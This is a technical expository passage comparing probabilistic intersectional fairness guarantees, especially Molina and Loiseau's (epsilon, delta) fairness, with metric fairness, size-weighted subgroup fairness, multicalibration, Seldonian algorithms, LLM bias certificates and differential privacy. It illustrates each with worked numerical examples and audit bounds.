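They prove it for the comparison with the population average, and the same reasoning works for pairs because U is at most ε outside the tail and at most u* inside it, and the tail has probability at most δ. In the three-group example, the bound is 0.223 + 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.255, while the actual mean is 0.060. The inequality is useful only to someone who can also bound u*.

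Work on fairness already uses tail averages across subgroups, according to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026). For example, *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the overall rate from each group's rate, then takes the weighted average of the largest gaps, including groups up to a chosen total weight. (Conditional value at risk is another name for expected shortfall.) This average never exceeds the largest gap. The paper proves that the number of samples needed to test it grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, whereas the number needed to test the largest gap grows in proportion to the number of groups.

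This measure can detect an excluded group, since a group's weight doesn't depend on how many of its members the software shortlists. But it still dilutes a small group's gap. In the three-group example, C's shortlisting rate is 0.3765 below the overall rate. With population shares as weights and a chosen total of 2%, only C fits into the worst set and fills half of it, so the measure is 0.188. However, Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the auditor choose the weights. If all groups have equal weights, C counts as much as A, and if the chosen total also equals one group's weight, the measure is the largest gap.

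Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, apply a tail average to the stability of a model's explanations rather than to its decisions. They use software that explains each prediction by scoring how much each input contributed. They change an applicant's data slightly, measure how much the explanation changes, and average the resulting stability scores within each intersectional group. For every pair of groups, they compute the gap in stability and a risk score that is high if either group's stability is low. MESD is a weighted average of the gaps for the pairs with the highest risk scores, with more weight on pairs further above the cutoff for inclusion.

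In one of Popoola and Sheppard's tests, on a recidivism dataset with four groups, a standard model had a stability of 0.73 for one group and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the others. They found that replacing the tail average with a variance could make such a model look fairer than it was. MESD doesn't weight pairs by population, so a group can't drop out of the tail just because it is small. But it pulls the estimates for small groups toward the overall mean to reduce noise, which can also hide a real problem. It also selects pairs by low stability but averages the gap within each pair, so two groups with equally poor explanations enter the tail but add nothing to the total.

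All tail averages depend heavily on the most extreme disparities, and in an audit these often come from the groups with the least data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that estimates for sparse subgroups can contain more noise than disparity. Emmer and colleagues report a similar weakness in finance, where a single additional data point can move estimates of expected shortfall much more than those of value at risk. They still consider expected shortfall a good measure, and suggest using four quantiles to check it against past losses. An auditor of U could similarly report ε*(δ) at several values of δ, including some very small ones.

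### Equal rates with unequal consequences

U compares how often groups receive a prediction, not what the prediction is worth to them. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) assign a utility, meaning the value to the person, to each combination of decision and later outcome. In their college example, two groups are both admitted at a rate of 80%, but 90% of admitted students in the standard group complete their degree, compared with 70% in the protected group. If completing the degree is worth $170,000 and every other outcome is worth nothing, the average member of the protected group is worse off than the average member of the standard group by 170,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = $27,200. If dropping out also leaves a student with $60,000 of debt, the difference rises to $36,800.

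The admission rates are equal in this example, so U is always 0 and the college passes for every ε and δ. Admitting everyone from the protected group would not close the gap, since a difference of $3,400 would remain even without the student debt.

Fadina and Schmidt also prove that any difference in the relevant probabilities, however small, is compatible with an arbitrarily large difference in utility. The proof works by making the utilities large enough, so the result is less alarming in practice, where utilities have limits. If none of the three utility differences in their formula exceeds K and no probability differs by more than ε (here a difference between probabilities, not a log ratio), the disadvantage is at most 3εK. With K = $170,000 and ε = 0.01, that is $5,100 per person. For decisions with higher stakes, the same ε allows proportionally more harm.

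Definition 2.2 can catch part of this if the auditor compares a different variable. Molina and Loiseau allow variables other than the prediction, so the auditor could combine the decision with the later outcome. At the college, 72% of the standard group and 56% of the protected group would then be "admitted and completed", a disparity of 0.251. For "admitted and dropped out", the rates are 8% and 24%, a disparity of 1.099. If the groups are the same size, 37.5% of draws exceed 0.223, so the college clearly fails. But the auditor would have to wait years for the outcomes, and the definition would still treat dropping out with a large debt the same as dropping out without one.

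### A different population

Whether a system passes also depends on who applies. Suppose the software from the three-group example passes nationally at δ = 0.02, with group C making up 1% of applicants. The company then uses it in a town where 42% of applicants are in group A, 28% in B and 30% in C. The software shortlists each group at the same rate as before.

| | National | Town |
|---|---|---|
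| C's share of applicants | 1% | 30% |
| Pr(U > 0.223) | 0.020 | 0.365 |
| ε*(0.02) | 0.105 | 1.609 |
| Tail average at δ = 0.02 | 0.643 | 1.609 |
| Worst-case disparity u* | 1.609 | 1.609 |

More than a third of the comparisons in the town exceed the four-fifths benchmark. Only u* is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on group size. The tail average also changes, though less than ε*(0.02). Fadina and Schmidt raise this as a general objection to using risk measures for fairness: the result depends strongly on the demographic mix, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the difference between any two groups is small.

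Molina and Loiseau see this dependence as partly desirable. They argue that a company shouldn't have to guarantee fairness for groups it almost never deals with, but that if its clients change, its decisions should reflect the change. This works only if the company recalculates δ whenever the population changes, separately for each place where it uses the system. A national δ can hide a problem in the town, since the town's applicants may be a tiny part of the total.

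The dataset may also give the wrong group shares. Himmelreich and colleagues note that disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, and that a group can look small in the data but be large in absolute numbers. Suppose C makes up 1% of the company's test data, but its real applicants are 59% A, 38% B and 3% C. The software passes at δ = 0.02 on the test data, but the tail among the real applicants is 5.7%.

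Applicants may also respond to the system. If people in C learn that they are rarely shortlisted and two-thirds of them stop applying, their share of applicants falls from about 3% to 1%. The software then goes from failing to passing without shortlisting people in C at a higher rate.

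## Other fairness rules that permit exceptions

Some fairness rules allowed exceptions before Molina and Loiseau's work, and the kind of exception varies from rule to rule. Some let the bound fail for a few pairs of people, some for a few individuals or small groups, and some when the dataset happens to be unrepresentative. These differences are easy to miss because the rules use the same few Greek letters with different meanings.

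### Similar people, similar treatment

The closest relative of (ε, δ) fairness doesn't use groups at all. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. Their rule needs a metric, a function d(x, x′) that states how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. Write h(x) for the probability that the software shortlists applicant x, since the rule allows for software that partly decides by chance. Perfect metric fairness requires, for every pair of people,

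|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, let a small share of pairs break this rule. They call a system (α, γ) approximately metric-fair if, for two people drawn independently from the population,

Pr( |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ) ≤ α

Here γ is a small extra allowance on each comparison, and α is the share of pairs whose chances may differ by more than their distance plus γ. Suppose two applicants are at a distance of 0.05, and γ is also 0.05. If the software gives one a 60% chance and the other a 90% chance, the gap of 0.30 exceeds the permitted 0.10, so the pair counts toward α.

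Like δ in Definition 2.2, α is a share of pairs, so it doesn't directly measure how many people are affected. Rothblum and Yona derive a bound on people from it in Claim 2.7. A person is mistreated relative to another if the pair breaks the inequality. If α₁ × α₂ ≥ α, then at most a share α₁ of people are mistreated relative to more than a share α₂ of the population. For example, if α = 0.01 and α₁ = α₂ = 0.1, at most 10% of people are mistreated relative to more than 10% of the population.

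Suppose that more than 10% of people were each mistreated relative to more than 10% of the population. If two people were drawn at random, the first would be one of those mistreated people with probability above 0.1. Given that, the first would be mistreated relative to the second with probability above 0.1. Both would happen with probability above 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but α = 0.01 rules this out.

Other choices of α₁ and α₂ give other readings of the same α. At most 2% of people can be mistreated relative to more than half the population, but everyone could be mistreated relative to 1% of the population.

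The claim is also looser than necessary for people whom the system treats differently from almost everyone, because it counts only draws in which the mistreated person comes first, although the pair breaks the inequality in either order. If 50 of 10,000 equally qualified applicants had no chance of being shortlisted and the rest were certain to be, the probability of a violation would be 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.00995. The software would pass at α = 0.01 but fail with 51 such applicants. The share of people treated this way can therefore be at most about α/2, as with small groups under Definition 2.2.

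Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that "particular individuals and even small groups might encounter bias and discrimination" under their rule, and that this is a problem in some settings. In return, the rule protects every large enough group, including groups nobody thought to list. By contrast, an auditor who uses Definition 2.2 has to choose the protected attributes first, and groups defined by anything else get no protection.

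This advantage depends on the metric and on how many similar people each person has. Suppose 10,000 applicants form 5,000 pairs of equally qualified twins, with every pair at a distance of 1 from everybody else. The software shortlists one twin from each pair and rejects the other. Every applicant has a legitimate complaint, but a random draw picks a pair of twins with probability of only 1/10,000, so the software passes at α = 0.0001. This happens because α is a share of all pairs, and almost all pairs in this population are too dissimilar to break the rule. Rothblum and Yona use a metric like this, in which everyone has one hidden counterpart, to show that perfect metric fairness can be hard to learn.

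Like Definition 2.2, the rule counts violations without measuring their size. Rothblum and Yona also study a version that gives larger violations more weight. It limits the average excess, which is the amount by which |h(x) − h(x′)| exceeds d(x, x′), averaged over all pairs, with pairs that satisfy the rule counting as 0. If the average excess is at most τ, the system is also (τ/γ, γ) approximately metric-fair for every positive γ. For example, an average excess of at most 0.001 implies that at most 1% of pairs exceed the metric by more than 0.1, since otherwise those pairs alone would push the average above 0.001. Rothblum and Yona introduced this version because it makes training easier, but they consider it harder to interpret.

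### Error rates averaged over many decisions

People often find it hard to agree on a metric. In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) avoid needing one by looking at many decisions about the same person. Their examples are targeted ads shown to an internet user and school admissions in New York, where a student applies to many schools. Each ad or school is a separate classification task. A person's error rate is the share of tasks, weighted by how likely they are to arise, in which the system misclassifies that person.

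Write E(x) for this error rate. A system satisfies (α, β) average individual fairness if there is some common rate γ such that, for one person drawn at random,

Pr( |E(x) − γ| > α ) ≤ β

α is now the permitted size of the gap, and β is now the share of exceptions. Suppose 10,000 students apply to many schools, and γ = 0.10, α = 0.02 and β = 0.01. The rule then requires at least 9,900 students to have error rates between 8% and 12%. It doesn't limit the error rates of the other 100, so the schools could get every decision about them wrong.

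Because the draw picks one person, β is a share of people, as it is in the variant of Definition 2.2 that compares each group with the whole population. The rule also implies a weaker guarantee that the error rates of two random people differ by more than 2α with probability at most 2β.

Even students within the range may not feel equally treated. One student may lose places at the two schools she most wanted, while another with the same error rate loses places at two schools he would never have attended. One student's errors may also all be undeserved acceptances, while another's are all undeserved rejections. Kearns and colleagues address the difference in error types with versions of the rule that equalize false positive or false negative rates separately. The difference in stakes remains, because the average weights tasks by how often they arise, not by how much they matter to the person.

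The rule also doesn't require the common error rate to be low. A system that tossed a fair coin for every decision would give everyone an error rate of 50% and satisfy the rule with α = β = 0. Kearns and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate system that satisfies the rule. The idea loses much of its appeal when people face only one decision, as in the job-screening example, because no other decisions can offset a bad one.

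### Weighting disparities by group size

The size-weighted rule from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, by Kearns, Neel and colleagues, returns to groups but involves no random draw. In the notation of Němeček and colleagues, who restate the rule exactly, a system satisfies it with limit γ if, for every group S in a chosen collection,

P(S) × | P(shortlisted) − P(shortlisted | S) | ≤ γ

Multiplying the product by the number of applicants gives how many more or fewer people from the group the software shortlists than it would at the overall rate. The values below are for the three-group example, with 10,000 applicants and an overall shortlisting rate of 47.65%.

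| Group | Share of applicants | Gap from overall rate | Weighted gap | People on the shortlist, compared with the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.0235 | 0.0141 | 141 more |
| B | 39% | 0.0265 | 0.0103 | 103 fewer |
| C | 1% | 0.3765 | 0.0038 | 38 fewer |

The software shortlists only a tenth of group C, yet C has the smallest weighted gap. Whether the software passes depends on group A, whose rate is close to the average. Even if the software shortlisted nobody from C, C's weighted gap would rise only to 0.0048, a third of A's.

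Němeček and colleagues prove that the group with the largest weighted gap is also the one whose share of the shortlist differs most from its share of the rejections. In the example, A has 63.0% of the shortlist and 57.3% of the rejections, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. The difference for C is only 1.5 points, because a group with 1% of the applicants can't have a large share of either list in an ordinary selection process.

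The rule becomes weaker still when the software selects few people. The company that shortlists 5% of applicants outside group D, and nobody from D, has an overall rate of 4.5% if D makes up 10% of the pool. D's weighted gap is then 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045, so the company passes with a limit of 0.005. With a limit of 0.01 and the same overall rate, it could exclude a group that makes up as much as 22% of applicants and still pass. Definition 2.2 also fails to detect the exclusion of D, but for a different reason, which is that its draw for the shortlist never picks D.

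The weights are meant to make the disparity measurable. In a group of 100 applicants, the observed shortlisting rate has a standard error of up to 0.05. Multiplying by the group's 1% share reduces this to at most 0.0005. For a group with share p in a sample of n people, the weighted standard error is at most √(p/n)/2, a bound that falls as the group gets smaller. The auditor gets a reliable number for every group, but can learn little from a small group's number about how the system treats its members.

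Molina and Loiseau use their artificial example of 991 groups to show that the weighted measure can miss differences between small groups. The second model in that example selects everyone in half of the small groups and nobody in the other half.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weighted gap | 0.00495 | 0.00495 |
| ε*(0.01), gap from overall rate | 0.005 | 0.505 |

The gap for 99% of the population grows about a hundredfold, but the largest weighted gap doesn't change, because it comes from the 1% group in both models. Each small group has a weight of only 0.001.

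The comparison is a little unfair to the size-weighted rule because it applies the weights only to the 991 separate groups, while Kearns, Neel and colleagues also allow collections that include combinations of smaller groups. If the collection included the 495 rejected groups as a single group, its weighted gap in the second model would be 0.495 × 0.505 = 0.25, about fifty times the value for the first model. Members of a small group can therefore get some protection if the system also mistreats enough similar groups and the collection includes a combination of them.

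When both rules use the same groups and compare them with the overall rate by subtraction, Molina and Loiseau show that the probabilistic guarantee implies a weighted one:

largest weighted gap ≤ max { ε × largest group share, δ × u* }

A group within ε of the overall rate has a weighted gap of at most ε times its share. A group outside ε has a share of at most δ, so its weighted gap is at most δu*. For the first of the two models, this bound is exactly 0.00495. The second model shows that the reverse implication fails.

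Himmelreich and colleagues object to size weighting on moral grounds. They call for "minimal justice", which means that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially not for groups that have historically faced discrimination. The size-weighted rule lets a group one-tenth the size of another be ten times as far from the average. They ask only that small disadvantaged groups get the same weight as others, not more.

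They also object that the rule discourages data collection. Suppose a model is accurate for 15% of the people in one group and for 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the company collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The paper misprints this as .014.) With any limit between these two values, the model passes before the company collects the data and fails afterwards, even though it treats everyone the same as before.

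The calculation keeps overall accuracy at 85%, although adding so many badly served people would lower it. If accuracy for everyone else stays the same, overall accuracy falls to about 72% and the weighted gap is 0.11 instead of 0.14. That is still sixteen times the original value, so the objection holds, but only if the auditor takes the weights from the dataset. If the weights come from a census or another count of the real population, collecting more data on a group would improve the estimate of its accuracy without changing its weight. Using such weights also helps with Definition 2.2.

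Researchers still use size weighting despite these objections. Němeček and colleagues chose it in 2026 partly because they could estimate it reliably. In most of their tests, they trained classifiers on 10,000 people with a limit of 0.01 on a weighted difference in false positive rates, so a group needed more than 100 members with a negative true label before the limit could constrain its treatment. One of their datasets has 56 million possible groups, but they never had to add constraints for more than 47 in any test. They concede that neglecting groups with little data makes the approach inadequate for intersectional bias, but argue that it's still worth checking the groups with enough data.

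### Leaving out groups below a minimum size

A rule can also leave small groups out instead of giving them less weight. Molina and Loiseau give the example of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of people who score 30% go on to have the predicted outcome. Multicalibration requires the score to be approximately calibrated within each group in a large collection, except groups below a minimum size.

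Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, take the same approach to differences in predictions. Their method covers intersectional groups that make up at least a set share of the sample, plus every marginal group, such as all women or all people over 40. For each group, they compare the distribution of predictions inside and outside the group, and the fairness gap is the largest difference. They include the marginal groups because a system could treat the large intersectional groups alike and still treat men and women differently.

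Their bound on the estimation error shows why they drop small groups instead of limiting the number of groups. Apart from a term for the complexity of the model, the bound is

2B × √( 2 ln(2nM) / m )

where n is the sample size, M is the number of groups, m is the size of the smallest group (or of its complement, if that is smaller), and B is a constant that depends on how one measures the difference. With B = 1, a sample of 10,000 and 100 groups of at least 1,000 people each, this term is 0.34. (The groups can overlap, so they may add up to more than 10,000.) Doubling the number of groups raises it only to 0.35. Including a single group of 100 people raises it to 1.08, which is too large to be useful for most purposes.

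Kim and colleagues conclude that with limited data it is impossible to guarantee fairness for every group. That is reasonable given what the data can show, but the resulting exemption can be very large. If the minimum is 1% of the sample, at most 100 non-overlapping groups can reach it, so at least 2,492 of the 2,592 European groups would fall below it. If the groups were all about the same size, all of them would fall below it, and the method would check only the marginal groups, so the software that favors younger women and older men could pass.

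Definition 2.2 limits the exempt groups' combined share of the population, as long as every group receives every prediction often enough to come up in the draw. A minimum group size limits only each exempt group's own share, so the exempt groups together may include most of the population. It also creates a sharp cutoff: with a minimum of 1%, a group of 100 people in a sample of 10,000 gets full protection, while a group of 99 gets only whatever protection its members have through larger groups.

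Kim and colleagues partly address this by letting the user add other groups, such as everyone who has the same values for two attributes. For example, if there are too few Hispanic women over 60, a user could add all women over 60. This would detect a system that mistreats older women in general, but might miss one that mistreats only the Hispanic women among them.

### Confidence that a bound holds

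A guarantee can cover everybody and still come with a probability. Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced a well-known example in *Science* in 2019 under the name Seldonian algorithms. The user of such an algorithm states a limit on undesirable behavior, such as a maximum disparity between groups, and chooses a small δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr( the system it returns breaks the limit ) ≤ δ

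The probability here is over the training data. If the data don't provide enough evidence that any system would satisfy the limit, the algorithm returns no system.

In this guarantee, 1 − δ is a confidence level. Suppose 1,000 companies each train screening software on their own data with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them end up with software that breaks the limit, and the guarantee doesn't restrict how far that software exceeds the limit or which groups are affected. The other companies' software stays within the limit for every group the limit covers.

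Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use software like that in the three-group example, which satisfies Definition 2.2 with ε = 0.223 and δ = 0.02. None of them has violated its guarantee, but each shortlists only 10% of group C. An applicant from C who is rejected by one company can expect the same poor odds at the next. A company can strengthen a confidence statement by collecting more data. More data would also improve its estimate of how often disparities exceed ε, but would not make such disparities rarer.

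A guarantee can include both kinds of probability. Rothblum and Yona call a learning algorithm probably approximately metric-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and its own random choices, it returns a system that is unfair to at most a share α of pairs. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to α and γ. Molina and Loiseau's term "probably intersectionally fair" is therefore confusing, because "probably" in their definition refers to a share of comparisons, as α does in Rothblum and Yona's.

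In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) sample sets of prompts from a chosen distribution and check whether a language model's responses are biased. The prompts in each set differ only in the demographic group they mention. The resulting certificate gives high-confidence bounds on the probability that the model's responses to a random set are unbiased.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, generalize the approach with a programming language for writing certificates of this kind. They argue that certification has to be statistical because some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts. The tester draws N prompts independently, counts the k acceptable responses, and computes a confidence interval for the true probability of an acceptable response. In one test, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24%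 chance of revealing private email information on a distribution of adversarial prompts. The 24% refers to the model's behavior on these prompts and the 95% to the reliability of the test.

The two probabilities also have very different effects on the number of responses a test needs. The next table uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that *Lumos* describes, and assumes that every response in the test is acceptable.

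| Acceptable responses, at least | Confidence | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 368 |
| 99% | 99% | 528 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 3,688 |

Reducing the risk of a wrong certificate from 5% to 1% takes 160 more prompts. Reducing the permitted share of bad responses from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many prompts. A tester can therefore advertise a very high confidence level with few extra prompts while still allowing a considerable number of bad responses.

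These certificates allow exceptions for a share of prompts rather than a share of people. If 1% of the prompt sets mention a particular religious minority and the model insults its members every time, the model can still give unbiased responses to the other 99%. The tester also chooses the distribution of prompts, so the certificate doesn't protect a group that no prompt mentions.

A certificate also depends on someone's judgment of what counts as biased. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops certificates for cases where the automated judge of the responses is unreliable, notes that any bias among the human annotators carries over into the certificate. If the annotators overlook insults against some group, the certificate won't account for those insults at any confidence level. The paper warns against confusing statistical validity with moral correctness and against relying on certificates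 alone when the stakes are high.

### The δ of differential privacy

The pair of letters in (ε, δ) fairness is familiar from differential privacy. Suppose M is a procedure that adds random noise to a statistic before publishing it. M satisfies (ε, δ) differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr( M(X) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( M(X′) ∈ S ) + δ

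When δ = 0, differential privacy requires that no result be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record in the dataset as without it. A positive δ allows, roughly, a small probability that this limit fails. Differential fairness has the same form as the δ = 0 version, but compares two groups instead of two datasets.

The probability in this definition comes from the noise, and the condition must hold for every person in every dataset. A procedure that publishes each person's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing about them, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. If the dataset has 10,000 people and δ is 0.001, the procedure exposes about ten of them each time it runs, but everyone faces the same risk.

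Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth use this kind of example as a warning in their 2014 textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. They consider a δ of around one divided by the number of people very dangerous, because it permits a procedure to "protect" privacy by publishing a few complete records, and they want δ to be far smaller. If used as a privacy parameter, the δ of 0.1 from Molina and Loiseau's census experiments would allow a procedure to publish about 246,000 complete records from their dataset.

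Dwork and Roth also discuss the argument that a method is good enough if it compromises the privacy of "just a few" people. They point out that unusual people may be the ones who need privacy most. They leave the argument open, saying that it calls for a social judgment about benefits and drawbacks, and offer differential privacy as an alternative for those who reject it.

(ε, δ) fairness shares its notation with differential privacy but is much closer to the "just a few" view. In the three-group example, a member of group C faces a disparity above ε in almost every comparison, rather than a 2% risk of one.

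A literal translation of the privacy definition would be stricter about small groups. It would require, for every prediction y and every pair of groups a and b,

r(y, a) ≤ e^ε × r(y, b) + δ

With ε at the four-fifths benchmark, e^ε is 1.25. In the three-group example, A's shortlisting rate is 0.50 and C's is 0.10, so δ would have to be at least 0.50 − 1.25 × 0.10 = 0.375, whatever C's size. This version is weak, however, when all the rates are low. The company that shortlists 5% of most applicants and nobody from group D would satisfy it with δ = 0.05. Because δ is measured on the same scale as the rates, it would have to be much smaller than the usual selection rate to rule out such cases.

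Differential privacy can affect people unequally even though its definition gives everyone the same protection. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, note that unusual records tend to have a greater privacy loss, meaning a larger ε, than typical ones. They also cite a finding that the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy for 2020 lowered the population figures for Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%. Such errors, which come from the added noise, can deprive a community of federal funding for a road or a school. This loss of accuracy is unrelated to δ, but it again falls mostly on small groups.

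### What each probability ranges over

The table includes size weighting and minimum group sizes because they leave some people unprotected, even though these two rules don't use a probability to define their exceptions.

| Guarantee | Probability of an exception | What it ranges over | Who may go unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ) fairness | δ | Predictions, and pairs of people who received them | Groups with a combined share of up to δ/2, and larger groups that rarely or never receive a prediction |
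| Approximate metric fairness | α | Pairs of people | About α/2 of people relative to everyone else, and anyone who has few similar people to compare with |
| Average individual fairness | β | People | Any share β of people |
| Size-weighted subgroup fairness | None | – | Any group whose share is too small for its weighted gap to reach the limit |
| Minimum group size | None | – | All groups below the minimum, whatever their combined share |
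| Seldonian algorithms | δ | Training datasets | Anyone, if the training data are misleading |
| Bias certificates: share of biased responses | 1 minus the certified probability | Prompts | The people whom the failing prompts concern |
| Bias certificates: confidence | 1 minus the confidence level | Samples of test prompts | Anyone, if the sample is misleading |
| Differential privacy | δ | The random noise | Anyone, each with a small probability |

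## Checking whether a system satisfies the definition

Definition 2.2 is stated in terms of the groups' true rates, but an auditor has only a sample. With many protected attributes, most groups in the sample are small or empty. Molina and Loiseau devote most of their paper to this problem, trying to bound the disparities between intersectional groups using data on one attribute at a time, which is much easier to get.

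### Empty groups and the choice of prior

The worst-case disparity u* compares the highest rate with the lowest. Molina and Loiseau point out that the lowest rate is what makes u* hard to bound. No rate can exceed 100%, but the rate of a group with no members in the sample could be arbitrarily close to zero, and the disparity would then be arbitrarily large. So if even one group is missing from the sample, the data can't be used to put an upper limit on u*.

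A common remedy is to add a few imaginary people to every group. In the smoothed estimate that Foulds and colleagues describe, the auditor adds α people for each possible prediction. If N(a) is the number of people in group a, N(y, a) is the number of them who received prediction y, and there are k possible predictions, the estimated rate is

(N(y, a) + α) / (N(a) + kα)

In Bayesian terms, α is the parameter of a prior, a starting assumption that the data then modify. For a yes-or-no decision, a group with no data gets an estimated rate of α/(2α), or 50%. This usually falls between the other groups' rates, so the group does not affect the highest or lowest rate. If the software treats this group worst, the estimated disparity will not reflect that.

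With very small groups, the result depends mostly on α. Suppose a group's true shortlisting rate is 25%, but the sample contains only five of its members and the software rejected them all. The next table compares this group with a large group whose rate is 50%. The true disparity is ln 2, or 0.693.

| α | Estimated rate of the small group | Estimated disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 1.25 |
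| 0.1 | 1.9% | 3.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 5.53 |

Molina and Loiseau saw the same thing in census data. With samples of 2,000 people, the smoothed estimate of u* changed a lot with α but hardly at all between datasets whose true values of u* were quite different. The estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, but only once every group has many members.

One of the more elaborate models that Foulds and colleagues propose first predicts a group's rate from its separate attributes, then lets the group deviate from this prediction if there is enough data to justify it. The estimate for older Hispanic women thus draws on data about older people, Hispanic people and women. Fitted to a tenth of the training data from the Adult census dataset, this model predicted outcomes in new data slightly better than the raw rates did. But for a group with few members, it more or less assumes that combining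 the attributes has no unusual effect, so it is little help to an auditor who wants to find out whether there is one.

### When marginal disparities are enough

Proposition 3.1 in Molina and Loiseau's paper describes a case in which the auditor doesn't need intersectional data at all. It has two conditions. The protected attributes must be independent of one another in the population, and they must also be independent among the people who receive any given prediction. Then

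u* = max over y of Σₖ (largest disparity for prediction y between marginal groups on attribute k)

The proof uses Bayes' rule. A group's rate for a prediction equals the overall rate times the group's share of those who receive the prediction, divided by its share of the population. Under the two conditions, both shares are products with one factor for each attribute. The group's rate is therefore the overall rate times one factor for each attribute, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

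For example, suppose four groups of equal size have the following shortlisting rates.

| Shortlisted | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Women | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Both sexes | 35% | 17.5% | 26.25% |

The rate for women is 3/4 of the rate for men at any age, and the rate for people 40 or over is half the rate for younger people of the same sex. The marginal disparities are ln(4/3) = 0.288 for sex and ln 2 = 0.693 for age. Their sum, 0.981, equals the disparity between younger men and older women, ln(40/15).

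This example meets the conditions only for the shortlist, because sex and age are slightly associated among the rejected applicants. For a yes-or-no decision, the conditions can hold for both outcomes only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. If two attributes both affected it, they would be associated either in the whole population or among the people with one of the outcomes. When the conditions hold for both outcomes, the sum in the proposition therefore has at most one term above zero. Molina and Loiseau say the conditions are too strong to expect in practice. The software that favors younger women and older men meets the first condition but not the second, and the formula gives 0 for it instead of ln 3.

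### The general bound

Theorem 3.2 covers systems that don't meet the conditions. It adds a penalty to the sum of marginal disparities, based on how far the attributes are from being independent.

For each group a, let L(a) be the logarithm of its actual share of the population divided by the share it would have if the attributes were independent. If 30% of people are women under 40, while half of all people are women and half are under 40, then L = ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.182 for that group. The average of L over the population is called the total correlation. It is zero if the attributes are independent and positive otherwise. L_y(a) is the same quantity calculated only among the people who received prediction y. For every group and prediction,

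ln r(y, a) = ln r(y) + Σₖ ln [ r(y, aₖ) / r(y) ] + L_y(a) − L(a)

where r(y, aₖ) is the rate of everyone who shares the group's value on attribute k. An auditor can estimate the first two terms from marginal data. The theorem limits the other two with Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a quantity with standard deviation σ is at least t away from its average with probability at most σ²/t². The argument has four steps.

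1. Let σ and σ_y be the standard deviations of L and L_y. For one person, the probability that L is more than t₁ from its average or L_y more than t₂ from its own is at most σ²/t₁² + σ_y²/t₂².
2. The random draw in Definition 2.2 involves two people, so allow each of them half of δ and set this sum equal to δ/2.
3. Choose t₁ and t₂ to make their total as small as possible. The result is √2·s*/√δ, where s* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2).
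4. The two people's log rates can be off by this much in opposite directions, which doubles the error.

Any system is therefore (ε₁, δ) fair with

ε₁ = 2√2·s*/√δ + the sum of marginal disparities from Proposition 3.1

The first term is large unless s* is tiny. The last column of the next table shows how small s* must be to certify the four-fifths benchmark of 0.223 when there are no marginal disparities.

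| δ | First term | Largest s* that allows ε = 0.223 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.9 × s* | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 20 × s* | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 28 × s* | 0.008 |

If σ and σ_y are equal, s* is 2.83 times as large as either, so an s* of 0.025 means that each standard deviation is below 0.009. The groups' shares would typically have to be within 1%, in relative terms, of what independence predicts. Real attributes such as ethnicity, language and nationality are much further from independence than that.

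The theorem can fail to certify even a system that selects people at random. Suppose a company shortlists applicants by tossing a coin, so every disparity is zero. The applicants fall into four groups with 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the total, and each attribute splits the applicants in half. The attributes are mildly associated, which gives σ = σ_y = 0.199 and s* = 0.562. At δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only ε₁ = 5.02, which would allow one group's rate to be about 150 times another's.

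The problem in this case comes from step 1, which bounds L and L_y separately, although in a lottery they are always equal and cancel out. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the difference L_y − L instead gives the same formula, with the standard deviation of the difference in place of s*. This standard deviation is never larger than s*, and for the lottery it is zero. The change doesn't help with the software that favors younger women and older men, because L is zero for everyone. There s* is 0.476 and the bound at δ = 0.1 is 4.25, which allows a ratio of 70 to 1, while the true ratio is 3 to 1. Chebyshev's inequality is often this loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution.

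Molina and Loiseau give two alternative bounds. One caps the higher of the two rates at 100% instead of estimating it, which halves the term with s* but adds others. The other replaces Chebyshev's inequality with Chernoff bounds, which use more information about the distribution. This second bound is often tighter, but the auditor has to estimate more complicated quantities and solve a harder optimization problem.

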